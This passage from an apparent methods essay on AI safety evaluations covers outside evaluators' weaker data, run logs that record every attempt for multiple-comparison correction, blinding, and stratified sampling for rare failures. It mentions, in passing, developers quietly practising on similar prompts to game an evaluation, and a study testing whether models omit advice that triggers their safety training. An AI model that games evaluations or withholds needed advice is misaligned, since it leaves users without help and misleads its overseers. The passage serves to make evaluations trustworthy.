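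Outside evaluators usually have poorer data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead of OpenAI's recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for the private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An outside evaluator could therefore learn something useful about real-world rates, but might miss a modest difference between a base model and a tuned one.

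If the developer runs the evaluation, an automatic log can at least record the number of attempts. The safest arrangement is to keep the prompts on a server that someone else controls, so that the models can answer them only there. Each run then leaves an entry with the checkpoint, settings, seed, judge and scores. If the log lists 14 runs, readers can divide the 5% threshold by 14 and require a p-value below 0.0036. A developer could still practise on similar prompts without those attempts appearing in the log.

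Logs also preserve results that researchers would otherwise lose. Gringras kept only the harm-from-omission scores for the 245 main responses that Claude scored, so nobody can now recalculate several of the study's other results, including its main test of whether models skip the advice most likely to trigger their safety training.

### How much of the procedure evaluators already use

No published safety evaluation seems to have used the whole five-step procedure. None of the AI studies in this section formed risk strata from pooled scores before unblinding.

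The scaffolding study comes closest in how it handled the blind. Gringras registered the main hypotheses before collecting data, gave responses random identifiers, removed text that could identify the model or scaffold, and used hashes to verify the files. The blind mattered for only 19% of the responses, since a fixed program scored the rest by matching multiple-choice answers. His five-step blinding protocol has no covariate filter or risk strata.

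Williams and colleagues suggest that future work could use stratified sampling to find rare failures, by oversampling conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting the estimates for the imbalance. The risk groups would be used to choose conversations rather than to compare models.

A first attempt would not take much work. An evaluator who already plans to run both models on a fixed prompt set needs only a colleague to hold the labels, a script to add up the scores and a public place to post the hashes. Reanalysing an old comparison would take even less work, but its results would already be known, which was also the weakness of the reanalysed drug trials.
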